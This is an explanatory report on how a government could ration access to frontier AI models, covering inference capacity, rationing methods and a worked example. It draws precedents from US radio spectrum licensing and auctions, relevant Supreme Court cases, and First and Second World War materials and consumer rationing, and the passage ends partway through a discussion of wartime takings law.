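# Government rationing of access to frontier AI: mechanisms, precedents and legal limits

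## What it means to ration access to AI

Rationing means using rules or official decisions, instead of price alone, to determine who gets a limited good and how much. Governments have rationed sugar, petrol, radio frequencies and electricity. In 2026 the United States government began to influence which organisations could use frontier AI models, through objections, an export-control order and requests for limited releases. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. They are an unusual thing to ration because they depend on both heavy industry (chips, power lines, very large buildings) and a computer file that fits on an ordinary hard drive.

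### From training to serving

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly correcting those numbers to improve the network's predictions. This can take tens of thousands of specialised processors weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* The final values of the numbers are called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which takes far less equipment than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running the finished model takes a single cluster of a few chips. The weights of the top downloadable models take up about one terabyte.

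Most people use a model by sending a request over the internet to a data centre, and never handle the weights themselves. Chips there hold a copy of the model and compute the answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and providers measure and bill usage in tokens. The computing power available to produce these answers is called inference capacity.

A rack of AI chips can serve many people at once, but beyond a certain number, adding users slows everyone down in proportion. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled a large downloadable model, Kimi K2.6, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. For each new token, the rack must read all 500 gigabytes of the model's weights from memory, but a single read serves every user in the batch. Extra users therefore add little time at first. By Epoch AI's formula, going from 100 simultaneous users to 200 lengthens a full round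 of answers by about 5%. Past roughly 870 users, the processors are fully occupied, and doubling the users doubles the time. For requests as long as those that coding agents typically send, the limit is about 130 users. These figures are idealised, and real racks fall short of them.

### Where a state can intervene

Chips are the earliest point of control. A handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find those already sold. *LLM Harms* (2025) quotes two research institutes, AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which describe access to advanced chips as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". But chip controls work slowly, because they limit how much computing a country or company can do in the coming years and have little immediate effect on what anyone does with existing chips.

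Limiting electricity is a less precise way to ration AI. A grid operator can refuse a data centre a connection or order curtailment (a cut in use when supply is short), but the cut affects the whole building, so a power limit by itself cannot preserve a hospital's query while dropping an advertiser's. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the AI services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found none that meters energy per request.

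Controls on inference capacity and on user accounts are much finer, and providers have already built them for their own purposes. All four providers in Ansari's survey count tokens per request, identify the account behind each request, cap usage and offer some control by region. Anthropic's published caps in May 2026 ran from 50 requests a minute on its first tier to 4,000 on its fourth. To impose a quota, a state would mostly need to tell the provider what cap to set. Providers can also block particular capabilities, while leaving the rest of the model available, by filtering requests or answers. Ansari rates such filters as ready for use against ordinary users but inadequate against a skilled party who can fine-tune the model (train it further).

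These service controls work only if the weights stay with the provider. Once a developer posts them for download, anyone with a small cluster can run the model without an account or metering. Barnett classifies releasing a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Even a cooperative developer would struggle to prove it had deleted a model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many separate chips.

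### Short capacity and dangerous capability

A state may ration access to AI because capacity is short and one person's use leaves less for others. It may also ration access because it considers a capability too dangerous for general use, even though serving one more user costs little. These two situations call for different rules.

Not everyone accepts that access to AI will remain scarce. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) describes AI models as "non-rival in inference", meaning that one person's use takes nothing from the next person's. That is true of the model weights and nearly true of hardware with spare capacity, but several large providers were short of capacity in 2026. In late March heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google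 capped Meta's use of its Gemini models in June because it could not supply as much computing power as Meta wanted. Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. The demand figure rests on rough proxies, and the same analysis found enough chips for all current traffic if requests stayed short or medium in length. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured faster growth in capacity for AI agents, though still less than half the estimated pace of demand.

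Companies create some of the shortage themselves by using chips for research that could serve customers. Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI computing power, told Scientific American that recent reports put research and development at about 60% of the total. Anthropic's registration statement describes demand that has historically exceeded capacity and a strategy that puts frontier research first. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) infers from this that the company sells less than customers would buy, in order to keep chips for research. The paper concludes that a regulator worried about catastrophe should take computing power for extra safety work from the research share before reducing the customers' share any further. A regulator would need good records to do that, and Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log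 every job by type, user and chip-hours.

When access is rationed because a model is dangerous, the identity of the user matters most, and the number of chip-hours is irrelevant. The typical form is a limited preview, in which selected organisations get the model before general release or instead of it. More data centres would relieve a shortage of capacity, but they would not make a dangerous capability safer and may spread it. A company with too few chips and a model that is good at breaking into computers has both reasons to keep a release small, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which one decided the matter.

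The security argument for rationing is that limiting the strongest models to vetted users gives a state time to repair the weaknesses those models can find. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and one AI agent outperformed about 95% of the teams at a big hacking contest in 2025, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The main objection is that defenders outside the approved group also lose access, while attackers need only wait for another model to become as capable.

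When AI capacity is short and price alone decides who gets it, a hospital or small firm may lose out to whoever has the largest budget. *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (O'Malley, 2026) treats access to compute as a cause for the political left. But high prices also pay for new data centres. A state that fixes shares at a low price weakens the incentive to build, and has to guess at needs that buyers know better than it does.

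*Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) proposes on environmental grounds that, in periods of scarcity, scientific, climate-related and public-interest work could take priority over speculative uses and those designed to maximise engagement. The paper warns that efficiency gains lead to new demand instead of lower consumption. But without energy figures for each request, officials would be ranking uses by their apparent worth, whereas a tax or cap on polluting power would act on emissions directly.

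### Methods and the information they need

Price on its own is the alternative to rationing, but it belongs in the comparison, and an auction combines the two.

| Method | How it divides the supply | What the state must know |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Whoever pays the going price gets the good | Almost nothing about users |
| Queue | First come, first served | The order of arrival |
| Equal shares | Everyone eligible gets the same amount | Who counts as one recipient |
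| Quota | Each user, group or country has a fixed maximum | Identities, running totals and often past use |
| Priority | Suppliers fill some orders before others | Which uses matter most, and whether an order really belongs to one |
| Licence | Only approved users get access | Each applicant's identity, purpose and safeguards |
| Merit competition | A panel ranks proposals and serves the best | The likely value of each proposal, which takes experts to judge |
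| Lottery | Chance decides among eligible applicants | Who is eligible, and that nobody enters twice |
| Auction | The state fixes the number of rights and bidders set the price | How many rights to sell, and how to spot collusion |

Rationing methods that require little of the state mostly ignore need. A lottery requires almost no information about applicants, but *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* would allow one only among patients with roughly similar prospects, because choosing at random is wasteful when some would benefit far more than others. The same article objects that first come, first served favours people who live near the hospital. Online, it would favour people whose programs send a request the instant the window opens. BITRE, an Australian government research bureau, observed that import and grain-marketing quotas followed historical market shares, which favours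 those with a large share already.

Weitzman worked out when price does better than equal shares at getting a scarce good to those who need it most. In the model of Weitzman (1974), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, supply is fixed and the state cannot observe individual need. Buyers differ in how much they need the good, with variance V[ε], and in how much an extra dollar is worth to them, with variance V[λ]; a dollar is worth more to the poor. The advantage of price over equal rations is then

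(V[ε] − B²p²V[λ]) / 2B

where p is the price that clears the market and B measures how strongly demand falls as the price rises. A positive result favours price. Varied needs push the result up, and unequal incomes push it down. A higher market price also helps the case for rations, because income then counts for more. There is a version that a statistician could test: price wins if the variance of demand among people with the same income is more than half the variance across the whole population.

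A software company that runs coding agents all night needs far more AI than a clinic that makes a few queries a day. This difference in need favours allocation by price, but their budgets also differ vastly, which favours rationing. The formula omits who collects the revenue and whether a higher price would increase supply, both of which matter a good deal in practice.

AI companies already ration access. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) points out that a few firms determine access through price tiers, rate limits and use policies, and can change these faster than legislatures can write laws, but that their goal is shareholder value. Heim thinks they have chosen limits over higher prices so that everybody can use the product. They also sell faster service to those who pay more, which combines a queue with a price. *The Distributional Consequences of Paid-Priority Queues* (Corvalan, 2025) compares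 a single free queue with a free queue plus a paid fast lane. It finds that the fast lane benefits the rich and makes the poor wait longer, while people in the middle buy it once it exists, although they would have preferred the single queue. If the result carries over to AI subscriptions, strong sales of a premium tier are not evidence that customers like the system.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider can serve 1,000 units of work an hour but its customers want 1,600. The government wants 300, hospitals 200 and firms 1,100. To see how equal shares would work, suppose also that the customers are 3 agencies, 20 hospitals and 1,100 firms, with equal needs within each group.

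| Rule | Government | Hospitals | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal proportional cuts | 187.5 (62.5%) | 125 (62.5%) | 687.5 (62.5%) |
| Priority for government and hospitals | 300 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 500 (45%) |
| Equal share per organisation | 2.7 (1%) | 17.8 (9%) | 979.5 (89%) |

The last row looks absurd entirely because it counts a ministry and a small shop as one recipient each. Proportional cuts reward exaggeration, even though they look neutral. If firms double their stated demand to 2,200 while the others stay honest, everyone receives 37% of what they asked for, so firms get 815 units and hospitals drop to 74. Under a priority rule, recipients will exaggerate how well their work fits a priority category instead. For example, a company that sells billing software to hospitals will claim that it does hospital work.

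These figures also assume that nobody resells their units. If the priority rule allows resale and hospitals sell 50 of their 200 units to firms, firms have 550, half of their demand, and hospitals have 150. Both sides agreed to the sale and presumably gained from it. Weitzman accepts this about trade in ration tickets, but adds that the good may still fail to reach those who need it most. If the state was rationing access to limit danger, the sale defeats the rule's purpose, because nobody vetted the buyer.

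If a second provider has 400 spare units, the firms get 900 units instead of 500, or 82% of their demand. With 600 spare units, the shortage ends. Meta had an alternative of this kind when Google capped its use, and was already moving work to its own model, Muse Spark. There may be room for more such alternatives. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though the rest was not necessarily idle. If the aim is to restrict a dangerous capability, however, one equally capable model outside the rule is enough to undo the restriction, even if its owner can serve only a few customers.

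Suppose instead that firms can do 300 units of their work with a downloadable model on their own chips. They ask the provider for 800 units, receive 500 under the priority rule, and so meet 800 of their original 1,100, or 73%. Hospitals and government lose nothing. This helps in a shortage, provided the downloadable model is good enough for the job and the firms can get the chips. If the restriction is meant to protect security, however, downloadable models weaken it, and how much depends on how far they trail the frontier. In May 2026 Epoch AI ranked Kimi K2.6 as the most capable downloadable model. It was close to the level that OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached the previous August and 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. On that evidence, restricting a frontier model delays access to similar capabilities by about nine months, after which users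 can run a comparable model without an account that a provider could close.

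## Radio spectrum: from licences to auctions, 1912 to today

Since 1912 the United States has allocated radio frequencies by queue, merit competition, lottery and auction, as Hazlett recounts in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (1998). The radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that can carry communications, from 3,000 to 300 billion wave peaks a second. Two nearby transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, and a listener may hear neither, so a radio licence reserves a frequency in a given area for its holder.

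### First come, first served

In 1912, when radio mostly linked ships with the shore, Congress required licences out of concern for safety at sea, according to Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023). Regular commercial broadcasting began in November 1920. The Secretary of Commerce at first licensed every applicant and restricted only the frequency, location and hours, according to *Where Do We Go From Here?* (1997), a Congressional Budget Office study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore. The first station to use a frequency generally kept it, and stations bought and sold their places on the spectrum.

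Zenith Radio's licence limited it to two hours on air a week, and the company had moved to a frequency it had no permission to use. In April 1926 a federal court held in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corp.* that the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, had no legal power to impose those restrictions. In July Hoover announced that he would stop enforcing the old rules. The Supreme Court later recounted that almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, using any frequency they liked, and that existing stations raised their power at will.

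Bazelon and colleagues attribute the chaos to the loss of official restrictions. Hazlett blames Hoover's withdrawal, because the first-come rule had worked until then. He points out that courts were starting to step in, as when an Illinois court ordered a station to stop encroaching on the signal of the Chicago Tribune's station, WGN. One injunction is weak evidence, though, that state courts could have policed a national band. Both sides agree that someone has to enforce rights to a frequency, but they differ on whether officials also have to choose the users.

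In the Radio Act of 1927, Congress declared the spectrum a public resource and created the Federal Radio Commission to choose which stations to license, according to "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In May 1928 the commission told 164 of the more than 600 existing stations to show that they met this standard, and more than 60 stopped broadcasting. The Communications Act of 1934 transferred licensing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) but left the federal government's own frequencies to the President, so the army and navy never had to compete with private applicants for a licence.

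### Hearings

The FCC granted a licence if only one qualified applicant wanted it, and held a comparative hearing if several did. Each applicant filed its finances and technical plans. A broadcaster might also have to defend its programme plans, and a mobile telephone company had to show that it could build a network quickly. An examiner took evidence from the applicants and other interested parties, and the commissioners picked the applicant they thought would serve the public best. Losers could appeal to the courts.

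The FCC put the average time from application to award at 720 days. Bazelon and colleagues report that, once every applicant met the basic requirements, critics thought the final choice depended on trivial differences or political favour. In *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993), a federal appeals court struck down one of the FCC's official criteria, a preference for owners who would work at their own stations, because the FCC had no evidence that such owners ran better stations.

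The winning applicant paid nothing for a licence that could be very valuable. The economist Harvey Levin, cited by Hazlett, estimated that about 80% of VHF television stations' profits came from holding a scarce licence.

### Lotteries

Applications for mobile telephone licences overwhelmed the hearing system. The FCC planned two cellular licences in each of 734 local markets. It held hearings for the first 30 markets and from 1984 used lotteries for the remaining 1,408 licences, under a power Congress had granted in 1981. The theory behind the lotteries was that any qualified applicant would be acceptable.

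A citizen could enter once per market and had to show that they had the money and skill to run a network. Firms known as application mills sold ready-made engineering and financial papers that met this test. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or about 280 for each licence. Hazlett estimates that applicants spent $500 million to $1 billion in total, which works out at $1,250 to $2,500 per entry.

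The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026) quotes the FCC's 1997 statement to Congress that some lottery winners had "no intention of providing service to the public". They sold their licences, in some cases for tens of millions of dollars. The sales moved licences towards companies that would build networks, but the public got none of the money, and an award still took 412 days on average.

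### Auctions

Congress authorised auctions in 1993. The first, for ten nationwide paging licences, opened on 25 July 1994 and raised $617 million in 47 rounds of bidding over five days.

A licence for one region is often worth more to a company that also holds the licence for a neighbouring region. If the FCC had sold licences one after another, bidders would have had to guess whether they could complete a set. It therefore opened bidding on all the licences in a sale at once. In each round, companies could raise the bid on any licence, and the whole sale stayed open until a round passed with no higher bids. A company that was outbid in one region could switch its money to another.

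With auctions, the average wait for a licence fell to 233 days. The FCC compiled these averages while defending its auctions, and they cover different services and decades, so they show only roughly how much faster auctions are. By September 2025 the FCC had held 100 auctions, awarded 102,666 licences and collected $233.5 billion, at a cost of $2.8 billion. An auction in June 2026 raised more than $3.5 billion, according to the FCC, bringing the total to about $237 billion.

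High bids did not always lead to service. In a 1996 auction for small businesses and firms owned by women or minorities, the FCC let winners pay over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. Several bid more than they could pay. The second-largest winner, Pocket Communications, filed for bankruptcy owing $1.3 billion on 43 licences. In a sale that began in 2014, two bidders defaulted on 197 licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum*. Those frequencies lay unused until the FCC sold them again in June 2026.

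Congress also let the FCC's auction power lapse from March 2023 to July 2025, while members argued over how to spend the proceeds and which frequencies to sell. In Roll Call's *Spectrum authority lapse impinges on broadband 5G plans* (2023), Kathleen Burke of the consumer group Public Knowledge said that the high revenue had politicised spectrum policy. The law that restored the power gives her claim some support, since Congress timed the auctions in it to meet budget targets.

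### Coase's argument and the replies

The economist Ronald Coase made the case for selling frequencies in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), 35 years before the first auction. He argued that almost everything of value is scarce, including land and labour, and that prices usually decide who gets it, so scarcity did not justify the official claim that the government must choose broadcasters. Nor, in his view, did interference. Farming would also be chaotic if anyone could plant crops on a field and anyone else could then park cars on it, and the solution is to define who owns the field.

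Coase argued that once the government has defined the rights to a frequency and allowed their sale, they will tend to reach whoever can make the most of them. The government could auction the rights or give them away, as long as holders could trade them afterwards. Leo Herzel, then a student, had proposed auctions in 1951. The idea still seemed so odd in 1959 that the FCC's first question to Coase was whether it was "all a big joke", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*.

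Auctions since 1994 have largely refuted one objection to Coase, that a market in frequencies would bring back the interference of 1926. But the FCC still decides beforehand how strong a signal may be and, in many bands, what service it may carry. The record therefore supports Coase's view that the market should choose who uses the spectrum more than it supports the idea that the state can stop regulating it.

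Defenders of hearings also argued that broadcasters got free licences in exchange for public service, such as news and local programmes, and that officials could not hold a buyer to such a bargain. Hazlett answers that the government can write the duty into a licence before selling it, or spend the proceeds on the programmes it wants. Hazlett also cites research from the 1970s which found that the hearings failed to produce the promised programmes, and argues that they lasted so long because they gave officials quiet influence over what stations broadcast. Stations had good reason to avoid displeasing the FCC, which could decline to renew their free licences.

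The public-service argument is stronger where the users have little money or cannot easily organise. Bazelon and colleagues acknowledge that amateur radio operators and owners of cordless phones would struggle to bid together against a telephone company. The police need radio regardless of how much a frequency would sell for. The FCC does not auction the frequencies it keeps for such uses.

### What the Supreme Court allowed

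In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the broadcasting networks challenged FCC rules that limited their control over local stations. They argued that "public interest" was too vague a standard for Congress to delegate, and that denying a licence under it violated free speech. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It found the standard definite enough for radio, and held that the FCC could decide who used the airwaves as well as prevent interference between signals. The Court reasoned that because radio did not have room for everyone, the right to free speech did not include a right to a licence. It added that choosing applicants by their political views would raise a different issue.

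In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), two Michigan companies had applied for the same frequency. The FCC granted one application without a hearing and then scheduled a hearing on the other. The Supreme Court held that when two genuine applications are mutually exclusive, the FCC must consider both before granting either, because granting one first makes a later hearing on the other meaningless. The ruling rested on the Communications Act, so it does not automatically bind officials who ration something else under another law.

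In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld an FCC order requiring a Pennsylvania station to give the journalist Fred Cook time to reply to an attack it had aired on him. The Court reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government could require a licence holder to give airtime to others, and that listeners' rights came before the station's.

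The Court later confined this reasoning to broadcasting. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) it refused to let Florida impose a similar duty on newspapers, although few cities had more than one or two. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) it declined to extend *Red Lion* to cable television, because the exception rested on the physical limits of broadcasting and a market dominated by a few companies was not enough to justify it. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) it also declined to apply the exception to the internet. The Court has never overruled *Red Lion*, but a shortage of AI chips, which money and time can relieve, looks more like the economic conditions in *Turner* than like a full broadcast band. *Red Lion* would probably give a government little help in rationing AI, whatever protection the courts give to software itself.

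### Priority in wartime and emergencies

Section 706 of the Communications Act, *War powers of President* in the U.S. Code, lets the President order any carrier (a company that transmits messages for the public) to give priority during a war to communications he judges essential to national defence. He may also close or take over radio stations in a war or a proclaimed national emergency, and wire networks in a war or under threat of one. The government must compensate the owners. An owner who rejects the President's figure receives 75% of it and may sue for more, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §606*.

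In *No Congressional Approval Needed* (JURIST, 2025), a telecommunications lawyer calls the section "rarely (if ever) invoked". President Roosevelt invoked it three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, with an order on the control of radio stations and the priority of messages that stayed in force until 1947. The power would fit AI poorly, because a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI computes answers and does not carry other people's messages. An order to carriers could speed a ministry's request to the data centre without moving it forward in the queue for the chips.

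The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, manages three standing services that emergency users rely on in peacetime. With the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service, an official dials an access number and enters a personal code, and the network puts that call ahead of others for a free line. The Wireless Priority Service does the same for mobile phones when the user dials a short prefix. Under the third, Telecommunications Service Priority, hospitals, emergency call centres and other essential organisations register particular circuits, which FCC rules require carriers to install or repair first.

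An organisation must show that it has an emergency role to join. The two calling services make little difference on an ordinary day, because priority helps a call only when lines are full. They were designed to move a priority call to the front of the queue without cutting off anyone already talking.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Bazelon and colleagues call the spectrum "a limited but instantly renewable resource". A frequency can be reused as soon as a transmitter stops, but nobody can store the unused hours. Inference capacity is similar. A chip that sits idle tonight cannot serve an extra customer tomorrow, so a user who hoards a reserved share wastes it, as the bidders who defaulted in 2014 wasted their frequencies.

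Two radio stations on one frequency can ruin both signals, and neither owner can prevent it alone. AI providers already limit overload by capping their own users' requests, so overload does not give the government the reason to step in that interference did in 1926. A government might still want to move some users, such as hospitals, towards the front of a provider's queue. The telephone priority services are a better model for this than station licensing. They need a list of eligible users and a way to recognise them, and they do not affect other users until capacity runs short.

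The supply of inference capacity also changes much faster than the supply of spectrum. A band of frequencies never gets wider, although better equipment can fit more messages into it, so a licence lasting many years makes sense. Any quota on inference capacity would need frequent revision. If capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a right to a fixed amount equal to 10% of today's capacity would cover less than 1% of the total in two years.

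Auctions and lotteries would do little to keep a dangerous model from the wrong users, because they select by money or luck rather than intent. Regulators can examine intent in a hearing, but if downloadable models trail the frontier by about nine months, they would catch up long before a hearing ended at the FCC's old average of 720 days. Regulators would also have to approve any resale of access. The Communications Act requires the FCC's consent before a licence changes hands, but this did not stop winners of the cellular lotteries from selling their licences for a profit.

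Spectrum differs from AI computing capacity most in who owns it. Congress declared the airwaves a public resource in 1927, before station owners had secured property rights in them, and the FCC has since given away or sold licences to use them. AI companies and their suppliers own their chips, so a government that rationed inference capacity would be directing the use of private property, much as the US government did with steel and rubber in wartime.

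## War economies: materials, consumer goods and the courts, 1917 to 1953

The United States first directed private industry on a large scale in the First World War. In 1917 the government created the War Industries Board to manage war materials and set production priorities, according to *Acquisition in World War II*. Bernard Baruch, the financier who ran it, later argued that in the next war one powerful agency should freeze prices and decide who got what. President Roosevelt did not want a single authority over the economy, and built up controls in stages. In January 1942 he established the main agency, the War Production Board. It could make any producer in the country accept war orders and could requisition property, according to *Industrial Mobilization*.

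*Direct Controls*, an economic analysis from 1942, explains why the government was unlikely to meet its needs simply by outbidding civilian buyers. Large military orders led businesses and households to stockpile, which made the real shortages worse, and even very high government bids did not secure enough supplies. Because "wars are fought in the short run", the government could not wait for prices to solve the problem, though they might have eventually.

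### Priority ratings

From 1940 officials directed materials with priority ratings. A purchasing officer attached a rating to a contract, and the contractor had to fill higher-rated orders first. The contractor could extend the rating to its own suppliers, and they to theirs, until it reached the mine or mill. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942) put weapons, merchant ships and cutting tools in the A-1 group, locomotives and fire engines in A-2 to A-5, and farm machinery and health supplies in A-6 to A-10.

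A rating gave an order its place in the queue but did not limit how many orders could share that place. An official who rated every contract A-1 avoided blame if one ran late, and contractors put A-1 on their own orders for parts. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) says the rating soon became a mere "hunting license" for materials. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ratings, up to AAA. Each new top rating worked only until too many orders carried it, a process called priority inflation.

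In the same month, orders rated A-1 to A-10 received 97.5% of the copper that officials allocated. The Office of Production Management calculated that, at that rate, these orders would take 1,708,000 of the 1,752,000 tons expected in 1942. That would leave 44,000 tons for all other users, less than 5% of the country's 1940 consumption. The office acknowledged that ratings alone could no longer control scarce materials adequately.

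Ratings had also stopped separating urgent orders from the rest. A manufacturer with more top-rated orders than it could fill had to take them first come, first served. So the Navy might receive electrical equipment for ships a year away from launch while the Army waited for something it needed at once, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history from 1946.

No ranking could have satisfied every order, because the total exceeded the country's capacity. In January 1942 the armed services' programmes for the year totalled about $60 billion, while the board estimated capacity at about $40 billion. Supply officers also asked for materials early, to be safe. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort ships. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly because materials had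 run out.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The board's first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan. Each plant reported its orders and stocks, and the board told it how much of each material it could buy. The board did not have enough staff to do this for thousands of plants, and Time magazine blamed red tape for the plan's failure.

In November 1942 the board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, devised by Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had become one of its vice chairmen. The plan allocated only steel, copper and aluminium. Eberstadt expected that controlling these three metals would indirectly control almost everything else.

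The metal went first to "claimant agencies", each representing a group of users. The first seven included the War Department, the Navy, the Maritime Commission (which bought merchant ships) and an Office of Civilian Supply. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) told each main contractor to prepare a bill of materials before any metal was allocated. The bill listed the metal needed for one finished tank or ship, including subcontractors' parts and leftover scrap, and how many months before delivery the metal had to arrive. Agencies used the bills to estimate their total needs. A committee on which every agency had a seat compared these totals with the expected supply. Its chairman then set each agency's share, and the agency had to cut its programme to fit.

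Suppose the Maritime Commission wants 300,000 tons of carbon steel for 100 ships. The committee allots it 86% of that, about the average share for carbon steel in the last quarter of 1943. The 258,000 tons is enough for 86 ships, so the commission must decide which shipyards lose orders. It gives one yard an order for ten ships.

| Recipient | Allotment (tons) | Buys from mills itself | Passes on |
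|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime Commission | 258,000 | 0 | 258,000 to shipyards, including 30,000 to this yard |
| Shipyard | 30,000 | 28,000 | 2,000 to subcontractors, including 200 to a rudder maker |
| Rudder maker | 200 | 150 | 50 to a forge that makes rudder shafts |
| Forge | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Each share came with an allotment number, which worked as a ration ticket. The forge quoted the number when it ordered its 50 tons, and the mill reported the shipment to the board. Cheating carried a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Each share also covered a particular period. If a ship is due in September and its rudder shaft needs five months of forging, machining and fitting, the forge must have the steel in April.

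An agency could no longer get more steel by calling everything urgent. If it gave more steel to one type of ship, it had less for another.

An agency could hand out 105% of its monthly allotment, which put pressure on the mills to produce more. Makers of common goods such as generators and kitchenware had too many customers for each order to be traced, so they got their metal through the board's own industry branches. The Office of War Information's *Victory* (1942) quotes Leon Henderson, the head of civilian supply, as saying that cars, refrigerators, housing and similar civilian goods would get 1.5% of the steel and less than 1% of the copper.

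Using statistical tests on monthly figures, Landon-Lane and Rockoff found no jump in total munitions output when the plan began. Most historians have credited the plan with rescuing war production, because munitions output rose from about $32 billion in 1942 to $56 billion in 1943 at constant prices. But output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Growth sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Agencies also passed on only 93% of their carbon steel in the third quarter of 1943, which suggests that steel was no longer very scarce. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think that new factories took time to build.

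The monthly figures make it unlikely that the plan caused the boom. They are less informative about the cuts to military programmes that came before the plan. The Army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, close to what industry delivered that year. The board pressed for such cuts by comparing total claims with capacity, a calculation the plan later made routine.

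The plan also did little for components such as valves and motors, which came in many varieties and could delay a ship even when all its steel was available. The board was already scheduling the production and delivery of some scarce parts, such as compressors and jewel bearings. In 1943 it extended this control to more parts, but dropped some of the new rules within a year because of the paperwork.

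Landon-Lane and Rockoff see the Controlled Materials Plan as a retreat from detailed planning, since it covered few materials and left most choices to agencies and contractors. A government could divide AI computing power in a similar way, by giving each ministry or sector a quarterly share of chip-hours and letting it choose among its own projects.

### Household rationing

Shortages at home came partly from prosperity. American officials expected a 1943 meat supply of 140 pounds per civilian, 14 pounds more than the prewar average. But people had more money and could not spend it on new cars or washing machines, so they would have bought about 164 pounds each. Without rationing, the meat would have gone to the customers who arrived first or knew the butcher best.

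The Office of Price Administration ran household rationing through thousands of local boards, staffed largely by volunteers. Coupons for some goods entitled the holder to a fixed amount. In 1942 the ration was about half a pound of sugar a week, and a pound of coffee every five weeks for each adult.

In early 1943 the office introduced point rationing, which gave each person 16 red points a week for meat, butter, other fats and cheese, and 48 blue points a month for tinned and other processed foods. Shoppers paid in both points and money, so points worked as a second currency. A pound of butter cost 8 points at first and 16 by the end of the year. Officials could reduce demand for butter by raising its point price, and families could still choose between butter and beef.

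The government rationed petrol by class of driver. Nationwide rationing began in December 1942, mainly to save tyres, because Japan had seized most of the world's rubber plantations. An ordinary motorist had an A card, worth about four gallons a week at first. People who needed their cars for work could apply for a B card, while doctors and others with essential duties could get a C card. Local boards judged these claims, which gave drivers a reason to exaggerate. An earlier scheme on the East Coast included an unlimited X card, and the public was furious when many members of Congress took one.

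Britain began food rationing in January 1940. A typical weekly ration in the middle of the war included 4 ounces of bacon, 8 of sugar, 2 of butter and 2 of tea. Households registered with particular shops, and the Ministry of Food supplied each shop according to its number of customers. A points scheme for tinned food followed in December 1941. Clothes rationing had begun in June 1941. Each person got 66 coupons a year, and a man's suit took 26. In July 1942 the government abolished the basic petrol ration for private motoring, and after that only drivers with an approved need could buy petrol.

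The evidence on compliance is patchy. The Office of War Information reported that American inspectors visited more than 10,000 shops in four weeks in autumn 1942, and that the government then sent warnings to more than 4,000 retailers. The warnings concerned price ceilings and the inspectors concentrated on groceries, so these figures do not measure how many shops broke ration rules. In 1944 officials estimated that about 5% of petrol was going to the black market, much of it through stolen or counterfeit coupons. Meat was harder to police because small slaughterhouses could sell it outside official channels. In 1948, when petrol was still short, Britain started dyeing commercial petrol red so that police could recognise it in the tanks of private cars.

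The British left bread and potatoes off the ration throughout the war, so a labourer could still fill up. Rich and poor had the same basic ration. Restaurants were the obvious gap because they served meals without coupons, and in 1942 the government capped the price of a meal at five shillings. People were less patient after the war, and bread rationing, introduced in 1946, caused an outcry that the much broader wartime controls never had. The anger over the American X cards had a different cause, since petrol really was short but the exemptions had gone to the people in charge.

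### What the courts allowed

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Many companies lost goods, customers or control of their plants during the two world wars, and the central question in several lawsuits was whether the government had taken anything from the company that sued.

A customer usually gets no compensation when the government requisitions its supplier's goods. Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from Allegheny Steel below the market price. In 1917 the government requisitioned all the plate that Allegheny would make the following year and told it not to fill Omnia's order. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused Omnia compensation, writing that "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things". The government had made Omnia's contract worthless by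 taking Allegheny's steel, but it had not taken the contract for its own use.
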